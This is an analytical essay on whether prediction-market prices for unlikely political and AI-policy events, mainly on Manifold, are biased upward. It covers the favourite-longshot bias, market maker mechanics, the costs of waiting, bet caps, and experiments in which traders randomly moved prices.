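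Manifold's calibration chart, *Overall Calibration*, can't establish whether small markets give unlikely political events too high a probability, because it uses a sample of trades on settled questions with at least 15 traders. The median market in Chen and colleagues' sample had 12.

None of these sources examines political prices below 10% separately. The favourite-longshot bias and a Yes bias would both make such prices too high, so Manifold's 5% on a suspended election was more likely too high than too low. The size of the error is unknown, because an average error of 6 or 8 points can't apply to a price of 5%, and the corrections from Kalshi and Polymarket may not apply to Manifold, which uses play money.

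### How little a record can prove at 2%

Manifold's record could be used to measure the size of the error, but at very low prices this would take an enormous number of markets. Suppose 100 independent markets all stand at 2%. If the prices are right, two of the events should happen on average, but there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that none do. If the true chance is 1%, the probability that none happen is 37%. A planner who sees none of the 100 events happen has therefore learned little about whether the true chance is 1% or 2%.

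The number of markets needed to tell the two apart is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the price, 0.02, and p₁ is the true chance, 0.01. The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly rejecting an accurate price to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the error. The test needs about 1,300 independent markets, in which about 26 events would happen if the price were right and 13 if it were double the true chance. At a price of 5% and a true chance of 2.5%, it needs about 500.

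Manifold has far too few markets on war for the first test. The withdrawn analysis included 1,191 markets tagged "wars", at all prices. About 21% of them resolved YES, so most can't have been events with a 2% chance of happening.

The Brier score also makes this kind of error hard to see. If the true chance is p and the price is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Pricing a 1% event at 5% makes the risk look five times as large as it is, but adds (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to the 0.0099 that a perfect forecaster would get. Pricing an even chance at 54% adds the same amount, though that error would rarely change a decision.

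The logarithmic score treats the two errors differently. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the error adds p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) to the expected score.

| True chance | Price | Added to the Brier score | Added to the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
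| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.0247 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.0413 |

The logarithmic score penalizes pricing a 1% event at 5% nearly eight times as heavily as pricing an even chance at 54%. It penalizes pricing a 5% event at 1% more heavily still, which suits planners who would rather overprepare than underprepare. It is therefore the better score for comparing forecasters on rare political events.

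Comparing forecasts of unlikely events by logarithmic score depends on a few outcomes. Suppose two people forecast 100 independent events, each with a true chance of 1%. One correctly says 1% every time and the other says 5%. The second person gets the better logarithmic score whenever three or more of the events happen, which is about 8% of the time.

### Linked markets

Those calculations assume that the markets are independent, and political markets often aren't. Manifold has separate markets on an invasion of Taiwan before 2027, an invasion before 2030 and a blockade. If the region stays calm, they will all settle as NO, but a single war could settle several as YES.

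In the extreme case, 50 markets priced at 2% all depend on the same crisis. If the prices are right, there is a 98% chance that none of the 50 events happen and a 2% chance that they all do. If none happened, a researcher who treated the markets as independent would take this as some evidence that the prices were too high, even though they had only observed that one crisis didn't happen.

Markets on the same crisis are usually less closely linked than this. A standard adjustment divides the number of markets by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of markets on each crisis and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. If the required 1,300 markets cover only 26 crises, with 50 markets on each and a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1,300 ÷ 25.5, or about 51, independent markets.

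The same problem affects the large samples from the real-money exchanges. When Le allowed for links between trades on the same event, the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, became about 50 times as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this increase is equivalent to dividing the sample by 50², or 2,500. On that basis, Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades contain about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

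### Markets that have not settled

Researchers can only score markets that have settled, so the record contains few long-dated ones. Chen and colleagues' collection of Manifold markets starts in 2021, so none with a horizon of more than about five years can have reached its deadline. Studies of the real-money exchanges don't fill the gap. Bürgi and colleagues looked at the last ten days of each contract, and Le put all prices from more than a month before the end into one group, whether they came from five weeks or a year before.

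Long-dated markets that settle early are a misleading sample. A market on an invasion before 2030 can settle as YES as soon as the invasion happens, but it can't settle as NO until the deadline. Suppose 100 independent markets on events before 2030 opened at the start of 2025, all priced at 20%, and that each event's true chance was 10%, spread evenly over the five years. By the end of 2026, about four of the events will have happened and the rest of the markets will still be open. A researcher who scored only the settled markets would find that every event priced at 20% had happened, and would conclude that the prices were far too low when they were actually double the true chance.

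The solution is to wait until a market's original deadline has passed before scoring it, even if it settled early. This is difficult on Manifold because the site overwrites the closing date of any market that settles early, a problem that came up with the withdrawn analysis.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ran a version of this check on Polymarket, keeping only the settled markets that were due to close at least 90 days before their data ended. With every contract counted equally, the 6.3% loss on longshots became a 30.7% gain, while the loss per dollar grew from 19.3% to 24.4%. The restriction also removed many short markets from the most recent months, so slow settlement may not be the main reason for the change. Because the choice of closing dates can turn a loss into a large gain, the average over contracts is an unreliable basis for correcting the price of a contract with years left to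 run.

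## Why might a low price stay too high for years?

If a contract trades at 5% and the event has a 1% chance, a trader can expect to profit by betting against it. But the profit is small, and the trader has to put up a large stake and perhaps wait years to get it back. The price can therefore stay too high even when everyone watching the market knows it.

### Raising a low price is cheap

Traders on Manifold bet against an automated market maker. The simplest kind, a constant-product market maker, holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares and keeps y × n at the same value after every bet. The price of YES is:

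price = n ÷ (y + n)

Suppose a trader bets 10 mana on YES. The market maker turns the 10 mana into 10 YES shares and 10 NO shares, which is safe because exactly one share of each pair will pay out 1 mana. It adds all 20 shares to the pool, then gives the trader YES shares until y × n is back at its old value. The pool now has more NO shares and fewer YES shares than before, so the YES price rises.

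In a market where y × n = 10,000, the pool looks like this at two different prices:

| YES price | YES shares in the pool | NO shares in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 568.6 | 17.6 |
| 10% | 300.0 | 33.3 |

Each mana bet on one outcome adds one share of the opposite outcome to the pool. Raising the price from 3% to 10% increases the pool's NO shares from 17.6 to 33.3, which costs about 16 mana. Pushing the price back to 3% increases its YES shares from 300 to 568.6, which costs about 269 mana. The trader who pushes it back gets 284 NO shares, which pay 284 mana if the event doesn't happen, a profit of about 16. If the event does happen, the trader loses all 269.

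A new user could triple this price with less than 2% of their free 1,000 mana, but would need more than a quarter of that mana to undo the change. Even if 3% is exactly right, the expected profit from undoing the change is only 0.97 × 284.4 − 268.6, or about 7 mana, and few people would research a political question for that amount.

The imbalance is worst at the lowest prices:

| Price change | Cost of raising the price (mana) | Cost of pushing it back (mana) | Return on pushing it back if the event does not happen |
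|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 13 | 559 | 2% |
| 3% to 10% | 16 | 269 | 6% |
| 10% to 20% | 17 | 100 | 17% |
| 40% to 60% | 41 | 41 | 100% |

Manifold's formula adds a weight, w. The market maker keeps y^w × n^(1−w) constant, where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool, and the price is wn ÷ (wn + (1 − w)y). With w = 0.5, this is the constant-product rule. Setting w to the opening price lets a market open at any price with equal numbers of YES and NO shares. If a market opens at 3% with 100 shares of each kind, it takes about 4 mana to raise the price to 10% and 71 to push it back, a ratio of 18 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 under the constant-product rule.

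A different formula wouldn't solve the problem, because the imbalance comes from the contract itself. If one trader pays 5 cents for a share that may pay $1, someone else has to put up the other 95 cents. According to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), the large exchanges no longer rely on automated market makers and instead match buyers with sellers through order books. At 5 cents, a sceptic there still has to stake 19 times as much as the buyer.

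### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys NO at 0.95 when the event's true chance is 1% can expect to get back 0.99, a return of 4.2%. Over three years, that is about 1.4% a year. Even if the event were impossible, the return would be only 1.7% a year.

Selling early helps only if other traders come to agree that the price is too high. If the price stayed five times too high as the deadline approached, a trader who sold after one year would also have made about 1.4%.

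*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) compares long bets with a bond that pays 4% a year. The table below applies that comparison to five of the Manifold prices quoted earlier, assuming the true chance is half the price. Real returns would be somewhat lower than those shown, because buying NO lowers the YES price.

| Event | Price | Years left at the snapshot | Expected return on NO, per year |
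|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan before 2029 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.0% |
| US control of OpenAI before 2030 | 21% | 3.9 | 3.2% |
| US nationalises a major laboratory before 2029 | 23% | 3.3 | 4.3% |
| Delay or suspension of the 2026 midterms | 5% | 0.6 | 4.3% |
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | 35% | 3.7 | 6.7% |

Having to wait for a payout is therefore a good explanation for why the blockade market's price might stay too high, since the price is low and the deadline is distant. It is a weaker explanation for the longer invasion market, where someone betting against an invasion could earn more than by holding the bond.

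Manifold traders can't buy bonds with mana, so their alternative to a bet is another market. A skilled trader who made 2% on each 33-day bet, the typical length of a market there, and reinvested the winnings would earn about 24% a year, far more than any of the five bets offers. But many traders have idle mana and lose nothing by tying it up, and some enjoy being right. People with spare mana may therefore correct a low price in a market with years to run, but they aren't necessarily the best forecasters.

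### Page and Clemen's model

Page and Clemen turned the cost of waiting into a model of the favourite-longshot bias. Each trader has a belief q about the chance of the event and sees a price p. Money paid out later is worth less to them than money today, so for every dollar they tie up they want an expected b dollars back, where b is greater than 1. They bet only when:

- q > p × b, in which case they buy YES
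- 1 − q > (1 − p) × b, in which case they buy NO

Anyone whose belief falls between the two limits stays out. At a price of 10% with b = 1.1, people buy YES if they put the chance above 11%, but buy NO only if they put it below 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 2% therefore doesn't bet, although someone who puts it at 12% does. Because so many sceptics stay out, the price has to rise before the two sides balance. Above 50% the effect reverses, because YES is then the more expensive side, so prices at both ends move towards 50%.

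The exact effect depends on how beliefs are distributed, but Page and Clemen found it under fairly general conditions. They also simulated markets with 10,000 traders, some cautious about risk and some indifferent to it, and the price moved towards 50% in every simulation.

They then tested the prediction on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. Their data covered 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets that ran for about a month or longer. Many of the markets were linked, for instance because they were about the same election, so the researchers sorted them into 597 groups. They drew ten trades at random from each group to keep the busiest elections from dominating the result.

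Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and political events at that price only 10.9%. Political events priced at 80% happened 92.8% of the time. This bias toward 50% was stronger when more than 100 days remained, as the model predicts. Trading volume made no significant difference, although the researchers had already removed markets with fewer than five trades.

Page and Clemen used the first half of their data to devise a simple rule for profiting from the bias, which was to buy contracts priced above 50% and sell those priced below it. In the second half, the rule earned 9.55% on average, but that gain disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year. Traders that impatient, or with equally good bets elsewhere, had no reason to correct the prices.

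Two of the results don't fit the model well. Political markets had a much stronger bias than sports markets but lasted only slightly longer, 257 days on average against 236, so something other than waiting must have added to their bias. The model also predicts that trading will stop at very low prices. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should sell a contract with a year to run for less than 5 cents, because the profit couldn't match the interest. But people on Intrade did trade at such prices, and the prices closest to zero were about right.

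Page and Clemen suggest that the people still trading there may have wanted to gamble or to influence the price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found only small errors in Polymarket prices below 4 cents. The cost of waiting may therefore explain an inflated price of 10% or 20% better than one of 2%.

### Do interest and loans solve the problem?

An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open bets. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, b falls to 1 and any bet with an expected profit is worth making. Interest also helps traders who buy NO more than those who buy YES, because a NO share worth 95 cents earns 19 times as much interest as a YES share worth 5 cents.

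Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, yet its prices on long-dated contracts were biased. Page and Clemen suggest that bank interest was too low to attract good traders. A trader who expects to make 2% on each trade earns more than 10% from five trades in a row, and gives that up by locking money into one contract for a year.

Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026 it was too soon to measure the effect on long markets, so Maresca simulated it with language models as traders. The simulated markets lasted four days or two years, with or without interest. The traders received the same information in all four cases, and Maresca knew the true probability of the event, which nobody knows in a real market.

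Lengthening the market from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias. Maresca puts the equivalent figure from Page and Clemen's data at 4.7 to 10.9 points. Paying interest restored about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait, and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

The gap between 0.72 points and Page and Clemen's figures could mean that waiting for a payout matters less than they thought. Real traders know less about distant events, so Intrade's prices may have reflected both that lack of knowledge and the wait. But language models may also be better than people at resisting cheap longshots, so the simulation probably underestimates the bias in a human market.

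Data from real exchanges don't show a simple benefit from paying interest either. In Le's data, which run to the end of 2025, long-dated political prices were far more biased on Kalshi than on Polymarket, even though Kalshi had paid interest for almost a year longer.

Under an earlier scheme, Manifold lent traders a small part of their open stakes each day and took the money back when they sold or the market settled. If the daily loan were 2% of the stake not yet lent, the trader who spent 269 mana pushing a price back to 3% would have only about 36 still tied up after 100 days. Loans of this kind make it much easier to wait for a market to settle, but they also let traders bet the same mana several times, and some ended up owing more than they had.

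Manifold has changed its loan terms several times, so how much loans help depends on the date of the price. But no loan can fully solve the problem, because even if Manifold lent back the whole 269 mana the next morning, the trader would still be risking 269 to win 16.

### Does the price match what traders believe?

A low price can stay too high because sceptics stay out of the market. But the economist Charles Manski showed in 2004 that the price can differ from the average belief even when everybody bets and nobody minds waiting.

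In Manski's model, every trader risks the same fixed amount. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice*, give an example in which each trader risks $100 on a contract priced at 66.7 cents. Each buyer can buy 150 contracts, while each seller, who puts up 33.3 cents per contract, can sell 300. The market balances only if there are twice as many buyers as sellers. The price therefore reflects the share of traders who think the chance is higher than the price, not their average belief.

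The price of a longshot can be far above traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders each bet 100 mana. Ninety of them put the chance of a government takeover at 1% and ten put it at 30%, so the average belief is 3.9%. At a price of 10%, the ten believers can buy 10 × 100 ÷ 0.10 = 10,000 YES shares, and the ninety sceptics can buy 90 × 100 ÷ 0.90 = 10,000 NO shares. The market therefore balances at 10%, more than two and a half times the average belief.

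Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that people don't all bet a fixed amount. Somebody who thinks a price is badly wrong will usually bet more than somebody who thinks it is slightly off. They assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that they care about percentage changes in their wealth. Such a trader buys this many shares, where a negative number means buying NO:

shares = wealth × (q − p) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

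If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price then equals the average belief. Under other common assumptions about how people treat risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap between the two was typically small.

The reply is less reassuring for longshots. In the example with 100 traders, the formula brings the price down to 3.9% only because each sceptic stakes 74 of their 100 mana on this one question. Somebody who follows dozens of markets is unlikely to do that, especially for years. If each sceptic risked no more than 10 mana while the believers kept following the formula, the price would settle at about 16%, four times the average belief. When the probability is 1%, a price even one percentage point too high is double what it should be.

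### A market with a limit on bets

PredictIt, an American real-money market, for years let each trader put no more than $850 into a contract, a limit similar to Manski's fixed stakes. At a price of 5 cents, $850 buys 17,000 YES shares but only about 895 NO shares, so it takes 19 sceptics to offset one enthusiast if all of them trade at the limit.

Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage because they stop people from profiting by correcting wrong prices. In *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Zitzewitz (2026) uses PredictIt as a case study and examines how its cap affected prices.

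PredictIt's prices were sometimes inconsistent. In April 2016, its prices for which party would win the presidency added up to 108%. A trader could buy NO on all three listed outcomes for $1.96 and be guaranteed $2.00 before fees. Fees may have helped such errors survive. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that a fee on winnings, which PredictIt charged, can move prices away from the true probabilities even in a model where the two would otherwise match exactly.

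Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared PredictIt with four betting markets that had no such cap. In the last month of the 2024 presidential race, PredictIt had a worse Brier score (0.219) than the other four (0.166 to 0.185). This is only weak evidence that the cap did harm, because all the scores depend on one election, and markets that were more confident of Donald Trump's victory scored better whatever the reason for their confidence. PredictIt still beat the three poll-based models, which scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

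Some errors would remain even without the cap. In *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched Polymarket for logically linked contracts whose prices contradicted each other, such as an event priced as more likely by June than by December. In their simulation, an ideal trader who exploited every contradiction earned a risk-free 3.5% a week after fees. The opportunities lasted longer where they were harder to find or more expensive to exploit. A trader who could capture even part of that return would have little reason to spend three years earning 4% by correcting the price of a longshot.

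## How much trading does a market need before its price means something?

The obstacles to correcting a price matter less if traders get it about right to begin with, and a few traders can sometimes do that. Manifold puts the minimum at between 10 and 20 traders. But the experiments behind such numbers mostly involved people who knew the subject firsthand. Later experiments on Manifold itself found that a single careless bet can distort a price for months.

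### The case for small markets

*Prediction Markets* (Christiansen, 2007) describes play-money markets run in the summer of 2006 on the winners of 38 rowing races. The press hardly covers rowing below national level. There were 183 traders and no prizes. Each race had a contract for every crew, 399 in all. In markets with 16 or more traders, the final prices roughly matched how often the crews won. With fewer traders, the favourites won more often than their prices implied.

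Much of the error in the smallest markets comes from the software. Every crew in a race started at the same price, and each share moved that price by only 10 cents on a $100 scale. In one race, ten crews started at $10 each, five people made one purchase each, and the favourite finished at $18.16. The traders had a clear favourite, but its price was still mostly the software's starting price. The same can happen on Manifold, where the creator's opening price may last a long time if few people trade.

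The threshold of 16 rests on very little data. Only ten races had between 16 and 20 traders, so there were only ten winners to check the prices against. Markets with more than 20 traders looked worse until Christiansen removed one race, in which illness forced a British boat priced at about $95 to withdraw. Christiansen called the sample too small for definitive conclusions about market size.

Low prices closely matched outcomes in the experiment. At the end of trading, 243 contracts stood at $5 or less, with an average price of 1.73%, and four of those crews (1.65%) won. But four wins would also be unsurprising if the true chance were anywhere between about 0.5% and 4%. The races were also easier to forecast than an invasion of Taiwan, which may never happen. Some crew had to win each race, and the traders found out which one within days or weeks.

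Manifold relies on this study as well as its own records. On its *Track Record and Accuracy* page, Manifold used to answer the question of whether markets with few traders work with "Yes! And very reliably!" The version of the page stored in 2026 omits that answer, but Manifold still reports that calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. It says it has not yet analysed the effect of liquidity. The claim about trader numbers covers calibration but not skill, and the page's chart can't confirm it because the chart starts at 15 traders.

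The New Zealand exchange iPredict gives an even lower number, seven traders. Its blog post *7 Traders Is All You Need* (2008) traces the figure to the economist Vernon Smith, who ran trading experiments with students in the 1950s. Smith told each buyer privately what a good was worth to them and each seller what it cost them, then let them trade. Together, the students had all the information needed to find the right price.

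The rowers were in a similar position. More than 40% of those who answered Christiansen's survey had traded on boats they were rowing in. Christiansen also cites 12 markets at Hewlett-Packard, each with 7 to 26 participants, that predicted the company's sales better than its official forecasts did. A small market can work well when each trader knows something the others don't. Fifteen Manifold users betting on a Chinese blockade have probably read the same news, and none of them has seen China's plans. Calibration on Manifold may stop improving so early because additional traders who have read the same articles add little new information.

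Manifold's automated market maker suits small markets better than an order book. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared the two designs on 147 questions with more than 1,300 forecasters. The automated market maker was more accurate, especially on questions that had few traders or were newly posted.

But a market may still be a poor way to combine a few opinions. *Prediction markets* (Healy, 2010) reports laboratory tests in which small groups with complex information did better using repeated polls than trading through an order book. An automated market maker might have narrowed the gap. However, *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes a forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten in which prices on Manifold, which uses an automated market maker, did worse than a plain average of predictions from the same number of people. A planner who can reach a dozen well-informed people may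 do better to ask for their probabilities than to get them to bet.

### Accuracy by volume, age and subject

The withdrawn forum post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* is the most detailed attempt to measure how Manifold's accuracy varies with trading volume. It checks calibration and calculates skill scores at three points in each market's life.

At the lowest volumes, the markets were only slightly better than always predicting the base rate. Skill rose as volume increased from 100 to 10,000 mana, but most of the gain came within the first 1,000. Beyond 10,000 it stopped rising, and in the two earlier snapshots it fell. A commenter suggested that people trade more on questions that are fun to bet on, and that these are harder to predict.

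Age mattered as much as volume. Three days after opening, the price of a market that would take a year to settle added almost no information to the base rate. Early prices also had the 8-point bias towards YES described above. Long markets became informative later, and three days before settling they had more skill than short ones, but that is too late to help a strategist.

The results also varied by subject:

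| Manifold topic | Markets | Settled YES | Skill after three days | Skill halfway | Skill three days before settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| China | 683 | 26.4% | 0.156 | 0.301 | 0.659 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Wars | 1,191 | 21.2% | 0.092 | 0.342 | 0.697 |
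| Geopolitics | 780 | 21.2% | 0.092 | 0.255 | 0.627 |

Raw Brier scores would have hidden the difference in skill between US politics and geopolitics. Always answering 21.2% on the geopolitics questions gives a Brier score of 0.167, and a skill of 0.092 lowers it to 0.152. The equivalent figures for US politics are 0.229 and 0.171. Geopolitical prices had the better Brier score mainly because most of the geopolitical events didn't happen.

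Some of the missing skill is easy to recover. If early geopolitical prices were all 8 points too high, the error would add 0.08², or 0.0064, to their Brier score and lower their skill by about 0.04. Subtracting 8 points from each price would then raise their skill from 0.09 to about 0.13, which is still only half the figure for US politics.

The author withdrew the post because its filters relied on information from after the early prices, and all these numbers share that flaw. The volume figures have a similar problem because they are each market's final total, so a three-day-old market with 50 mana in bets counts as busy if it later attracts 20,000. The busy markets may have had better early prices because their questions were well publicised, rather than because of the later trading.

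The base rates also come from hindsight. Nobody knew in advance that 21.2% of the geopolitics markets would settle as YES, so using that figure as the baseline lowers the traders' skill scores. Dropping the markets with one or two traders, however, probably made small markets look better than they were.

The author planned to redo the analysis using the volume at the time of each price, but found it surprisingly hard to remove the hindsight while keeping the same markets in all three snapshots. The author hid the post instead and apparently has not published a corrected version. Until somebody does, the 1,000-mana threshold is only a plausible rule of thumb. The gap between US politics and geopolitics is probably more reliable, because the same filters applied to both, though they may not have affected both equally.

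Evidence from real-money markets is inconclusive on whether more trading makes prices more accurate. Polymarket's published Brier scores improve steadily with volume, from 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 to 0.02 for those above $1 million. But easy questions can also produce low scores, and neither Decker nor Page and Clemen found that busier markets were generally more accurate.

### Random bets in 817 markets

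Comparing large markets with small ones can't isolate the effect of trading, because they cover different questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing prices at random and observing how other traders respond. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) did this on Manifold in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

Between December 2023 and April 2024, researchers selected 817 yes-or-no markets and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In the YES group they bought enough shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, and in the NO group enough to lower it by 5. They left the control group alone. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. The bets contained no information about the events, so if the prices reflected only what traders knew, the 10-point gap between the YES and NO groups should have closed.

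| Time since the bets | Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Share of the gap that other traders had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10.0 | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Other traders pushed the prices back, but slowly, and most of the first month's reversal came in the first week. The 60-day figure is less certain than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.9 to 8.2 points. It also includes 46 markets that had already settled, where an earlier bet could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

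A trader who misreads the question or bets on a whim moves the price just as these researchers did, so the result matters even when nobody is trying to manipulate the market. If the result holds at low prices, such a bet that lifts a market from 5% to 10% would on average leave it at nearly 8% two months later.

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the recovery is slow because traders have limited money and dislike risk, so each undoes only part of a wrong price move. In a simulated market with 11 traders, the price recovered only 40% of the way, even after all chances to trade had passed. With 61 traders, it recovered 82% of the way.

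Traders also learn from the price. The simulation lets each of them revise their belief like this:

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief

A trader with λ = 0 ignores the price, and a trader with λ = 1 believes it completely. In the 11-trader market, the recovery shrank from 40% at λ = 0 to 16% at λ = 0.8 and to nothing at λ = 1. Somebody who has no idea how likely a takeover of OpenAI is may see a price of 10% and conclude that it is about right, so a wrong price can persist because people believe it.

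Some markets recovered much faster than others. The researchers compared them one week after the bets:

| Feature of the market | Share closed in markets with the feature | Share closed in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The question was also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
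| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the difference for total volume is the weakest. These features weren't randomly assigned, so a busy market may have recovered faster because of its subject. Even so, the pattern makes sense. Total volume includes bets from people who left years ago, while a trade from yesterday shows that somebody is still paying attention. A Metaculus forecast gives traders a reason to doubt the market's price.

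Having more traders helped but didn't solve the problem. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, other traders had closed only 37% of the gap after a week.

The experiment probably underestimates how long errors last in the markets that AI strategists use. The researchers left out markets with fewer than ten traders and those that would settle after 2025, which they thought might be easier to manipulate. The nine-trader market on nationalising an AI laboratory before 2029 would have been excluded for both reasons. They also left out markets where a 5-point move in either direction would have cost more than 200 mana, which removed many prices near 0% or 100%. The sample therefore provides little direct evidence about a price of 2%.

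Using real money made no obvious difference to how quickly traders reversed the price moves. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi planned a second experiment on 110 of these markets, moving prices by 4 points instead of 5. The gap between the YES and NO groups started at 8 points. It fell to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, by which time other traders had closed about 42% of it. The gap closed faster than in the play-money markets as a whole, but at about the same rate as in play-money markets with recent trading. The average bet cost the researchers $15.72.

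### Do manipulators attract correction?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that manipulation should mostly fail, because the further somebody pushes a price from the true probability, the better the odds for anyone who bets the other way. Manifold cites a paper by Hanson that found no substantial effect of manipulation on average accuracy in historical or laboratory data. In Hanson's model, a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because the money they are prepared to lose gives better-informed people a reason to trade.

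Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried manipulating a Manifold market about a possible scandal involving Manifold's chief executive, with the executive's permission. He spent 200 mana, then worth about $2, and raised the price from 4% to 95%. Forty minutes later it was back at 4%. He warned that this was not a great test, because a real manipulator might make small bets that move the price by only a few points.

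The size of the move matters because it determines how much a trader can win by correcting it. Under the constant-product rule, if the event doesn't happen, a trader who returned the price to its old level wins exactly what the manipulator spent. Undoing Alexander's bet would have required risking about 225 mana to win 200. In the earlier example of a price pushed from 3% to 10%, the corrector had to risk 269 mana to win 16. Hanson's argument is strong only when the manipulated price is ridiculous, and a plausible wrong price is more likely to mislead a planner.

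The amount of trading needed also depends on how many people are watching. In a market with 89 traders in Christiansen's experiment, somebody drove a crew's price from near zero to $75, and others brought it back to zero. Somebody then pushed it up to $38, and it fell back again, all in less than an hour. In a market with seven traders, the first trade raised the price of a University of London crew from $6.25 to $68.75, and only twelve more trades followed, too few to bring it down.

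Older field evidence favours Hanson. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, who placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to disappear within around 20 minutes. But horse races happen every day, and bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be. Traders betting on whether an AI laboratory will be nationalised have no earlier cases to go by.

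Quickly reversing a price move does not always make the price more accurate. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a market on whether a major statement about AI risk would appear within ten days. Traders saw no evidence for one and cut the price from its opening 50% to 10%. On the first day, a single user who worked on AI kept betting on YES. Each bet of around 300 mana made the price jump, and each time the other traders pushed it back down, but the statement did appear. In a thin market, an informed trader can look like a manipulator, so traders who push back against manipulation will also push back against informed bets.

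### Large volumes from a few accounts

Volume can also mislead people about how many traders set a price. In October 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported on a study of Polymarket's contracts on the Israeli election. The study found that a small number of users held most of the money. In one case, two accounts raised a contract from 0.7 to 6.65 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would have thought the outcome had become more than nine times as likely, because of trades that one person may have made.

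The accounts may have belonged to manipulators or to people who believed in their bet. Three months earlier, Israelinfo's *«Гаарец»: кто накачивает ставки на победу Нетаньяху на Polymarket* (2026) had summarised an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz into an anonymous trader who held about a quarter of the bets on Benjamin Netanyahu winning. Just before voting began, Polymarket gave Netanyahu a 27.5% chance of becoming prime minister and Gadi Eisenkot 56%, but the first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead. According to Israelinfo, people had by then traded more than $70 million in the main contract. If the large trader's bets had kept Netanyahu's price up, then without them the market would have given him an even lower chance and looked worse.

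The surprise shows that $70 million in bets can't make a close election predictable, though one result doesn't show that 27.5% was wrong. Bets were also concentrated, so the money can represent far fewer opinions than its total suggests.

A simple measure of concentration is the effective number of traders:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of each trader's squared share of the money)

If 20 traders have equal stakes, the effective number of traders is 20. If one of them holds half the money and the other 19 share the rest equally, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 19 × 0.0263²), or about 3.8. A planner who only counts traders would treat the second market as about five times as broad as it is.

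### Signs of a usable market

Twenty traders is a reasonable minimum, because it is the top of Manifold's range and above Christiansen's threshold. Volume should be at least 1,000 mana, though that number comes from the withdrawn analysis. Of the eight markets priced earlier, only four meet both minimums: the two on an invasion of Taiwan, the one on control of OpenAI, and the one on a delay to the midterms. The other four have fewer than 20 traders.

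A price that passes these tests is worth considering, but it may still be inaccurate. The average market in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment had 27 traders and 1,879 mana in volume, so many of the markets would have passed, yet random bets still moved their prices for weeks.

Recent activity is probably a better sign than either total. The date of the last trade matters most when there has been news since. If Congress introduces a bill to take over AI laboratories and nobody trades for a week, the price is out of date. A commenter on *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* suggested that Metaculus reacted faster than Manifold on the questions compared there because more of its forecasters came back to update their predictions. Perhaps few people do this in a market, since 97 of the 183 traders in Christiansen's data never reversed a position once they had taken it.

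An outside estimate makes a price harder to distort but less useful as separate evidence. If traders on the longer Taiwan market copy Metaculus, a planner who finds 35% on both sites has only one independent forecast. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, as long as both sites use the same definition and deadline, because somebody on Manifold has seen the Metaculus number and bet against it.

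Manifold shows traders how far a bet would move the price before they place it, so the cost of moving the price is easy to check. If 20 mana would move it by 5 points, a difference of a few points means very little. It's better for the price to cost more to move, but Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a move of the same size would then last longer, because undoing it would cost more too.

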